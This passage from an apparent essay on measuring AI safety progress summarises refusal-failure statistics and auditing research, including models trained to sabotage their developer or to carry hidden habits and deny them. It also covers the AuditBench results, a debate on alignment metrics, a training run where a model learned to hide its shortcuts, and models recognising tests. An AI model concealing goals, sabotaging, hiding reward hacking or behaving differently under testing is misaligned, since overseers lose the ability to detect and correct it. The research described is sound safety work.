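Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven general ways they could fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. Their analysis is theoretical rather than experimental, and they tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, although some overlap less than others. The progress curves provide little information about which defences would fail together, because most of the tests behind them measure one defence or one kind of failure at a time.

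Failures also differ in how often they arise and how much harm they do. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the request is in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

In one example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of test requests about self-harm and 15.2 percent of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Requests for sexual content were also far more common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests were gives roughly one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. The ranking could reverse if the weights included the severity of the harm, since one bad answer about self-harm may lead to a death. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, so a modeller would have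 to choose most of the severity weights by judgment.

### Change of regime

Nearly all of these scores need a reliable judge, and people may not be able to provide one for systems much more capable than themselves. Results on today's models may also not carry over to such systems, because today's models are bad at hiding things.

Anthropic's test of its own audits has this limit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor caught all three and accused neither of two harmless models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. The researchers conclude only that an audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

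Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, varied how well the models hid their behaviour. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 secret habits, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They taught the habit through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

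An AI investigator questioned each model and offered up to ten guesses about its habit. The researchers repeated the investigation with a dozen extra tools, one at a time. The best tool overall had a second AI model write many openings, which the tested model continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

| | Easiest group | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the habit | Documents | Example conversations |
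| Training against confessing | Milder | Stronger |
| Average success with all tools | 51.3% | 22.2% |
| Benefit of the best tool overall | From 40.2% to 86.6% | 2.1 points at most |

A progress curve for the easiest group would show a breakthrough, with the share of missed habits falling by more than three-quarters. For the hardest group, the same invention would barely change the curve, and the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with no extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of target could create false confidence, and say nobody knows which kind is most like future models. Even the hardest group may be too easy, because deliberately training a narrow habit into a model can leave clearer traces than misalignment that arises on its own.

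One reply is that researchers can measure this drop and plan for it. If success falls steadily as targets get better at hiding, they can at least estimate how much further it might fall. This requires test models that cover a wide range of difficulty, and current ones are much easier than the systems people fear most would be.

Another reply, drawn from Carlsmith's argument, is that people may never need to check a superintelligence directly. They need AI systems that can do alignment research about as well as the best human experts, and work at that level is much easier to judge. Today's curves might then apply for as long as people do most of the research. Carlsmith accepts that the argument is weaker if those systems are already working against their developers. In Google's small training run, a model learned to hide its shortcuts, which shows how a score could improve in that situation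 while behaviour got worse.

### The argument over numbers in alignment research

*AuditBench* carries out a proposal that one of its contributors made six months earlier. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) complained that alignment researchers struggle to say what they are trying to do or whether it is working. People who design model architectures don't have this problem, because they can judge a design by how accurately the trained model predicts text. That metric is imperfect and people could game it, but in practice researchers organise their work around it without much gaming.

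In Marks's view, the lack of such a metric causes several problems for alignment research. The field is hard to expand because newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can show which approaches deserve more money, so a few prominent people decide. Researchers also get little feedback on a project until they publish it. He proposed that auditing researchers aim to build tools that help an AI investigator find hidden problems in a standard set of test models. He added that the field had only one high-quality test model for this purpose, so he was claiming only that this was the right kind of measure.

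Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. He argued that great science comes from new ways of seeing a problem, which can't be scored on the old scale. He said physicists after Galileo would have lost most of the later progress if they had picked a number to improve, because they couldn't have known which number mattered. He wanted young researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimise proxies that others had designed. "Bad metrics are worse than no metrics," he wrote, because they mislead people.

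Marks agreed with that last claim. He said he was calling for one metric that he had thought about carefully, not for metrics in general, and asked critics to say what was wrong with it. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove that an insight is real. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether anyone understands alignment well enough yet to choose a good metric.

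Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, worried mainly that the test models would be unlike the cases he feared most, since current models are poor at keeping secrets. Fabien Roger expected that most auditing methods would work either almost always or almost never on a given test model, and that their success would vary greatly between models. He thought progress might come as a series of separate tricks, each solving one part of the problem. If so, auditing would have no steady r to estimate, even with perfect records of effort.

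The results since then support parts of both sides. The benchmark gave researchers information they would not otherwise have had. Several tools that produced useful evidence in separate tests did not help the investigator, which ignored them, followed false leads or failed to interpret the evidence. Sparse autoencoders had no established score for their usefulness in discovery before the benchmark, and they helped little on average. In one case, though, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with them and 1 of 16 without.

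But Roger predicted the large differences between groups of targets, and they also show how Ngo's fear could come true. The best tool had models continue plain text, which suits models that learned their behaviors from documents. A researcher who tried only to raise the average score could spend years getting better at detecting test models made in one particular way.

Wang and colleagues give an example of a metric that would mislead anyone who optimised it. The benchmark that asks models to judge other agents' records uses the F1 score, which gives no direct credit for recognising harmless behaviour. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

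F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A model that had learned nothing and labeled every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

On the evidence so far, Marks and Ngo are both right: a metric can help researchers compare tools, but it can also misdirect their work. Ngo's point matters more for estimating returns, because once a field adopts a metric, researchers move towards work that improves it. The curve may therefore rise fastest while research on everything else slows down.

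### Inferences that survive

The curves can support claims about one part of safety. When two models are tested on the same attacks with the same judge and budget, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were, the difference in their results is good evidence about those attacks and that developer. Such results could be used in a race model that has a separate r for each part of safety instead of one r for the whole field.

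Low scores can also limit claims about overall safety. If safety needs several parts to work, the probability that they all work can't be higher than the probability that the weakest one does, whether or not their failures are related. In the earlier example, the part at 0.2 limits the total to at most 0.2, and we can't tell from the parts at 0.9 how much lower it might be. This limit applies only to parts that safety needs, so it doesn't apply to image classifiers that no safety system uses or to a defence with an independent backup.

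Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This makes sense for attacks, because a real attacker can use anything the testers used and more. It makes less sense for misbehaviour without an attacker, because tests designed to provoke destructive actions probably produce them far more often than ordinary work does.

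The 30-fold fall in covert actions is strong evidence that extra alignment work achieves something, even if models getting better at recognizing tests explains some of the fall. Work on robust accuracy has a precise goal and automatic scoring, but the estimates of r there are all below 1, so these features don't guarantee high returns. That is a reason not to assume that r is high for alignment as a whole. It doesn't set an upper limit on r, because the image problem may be unusually hard and some problems without a score may turn out to be easier.
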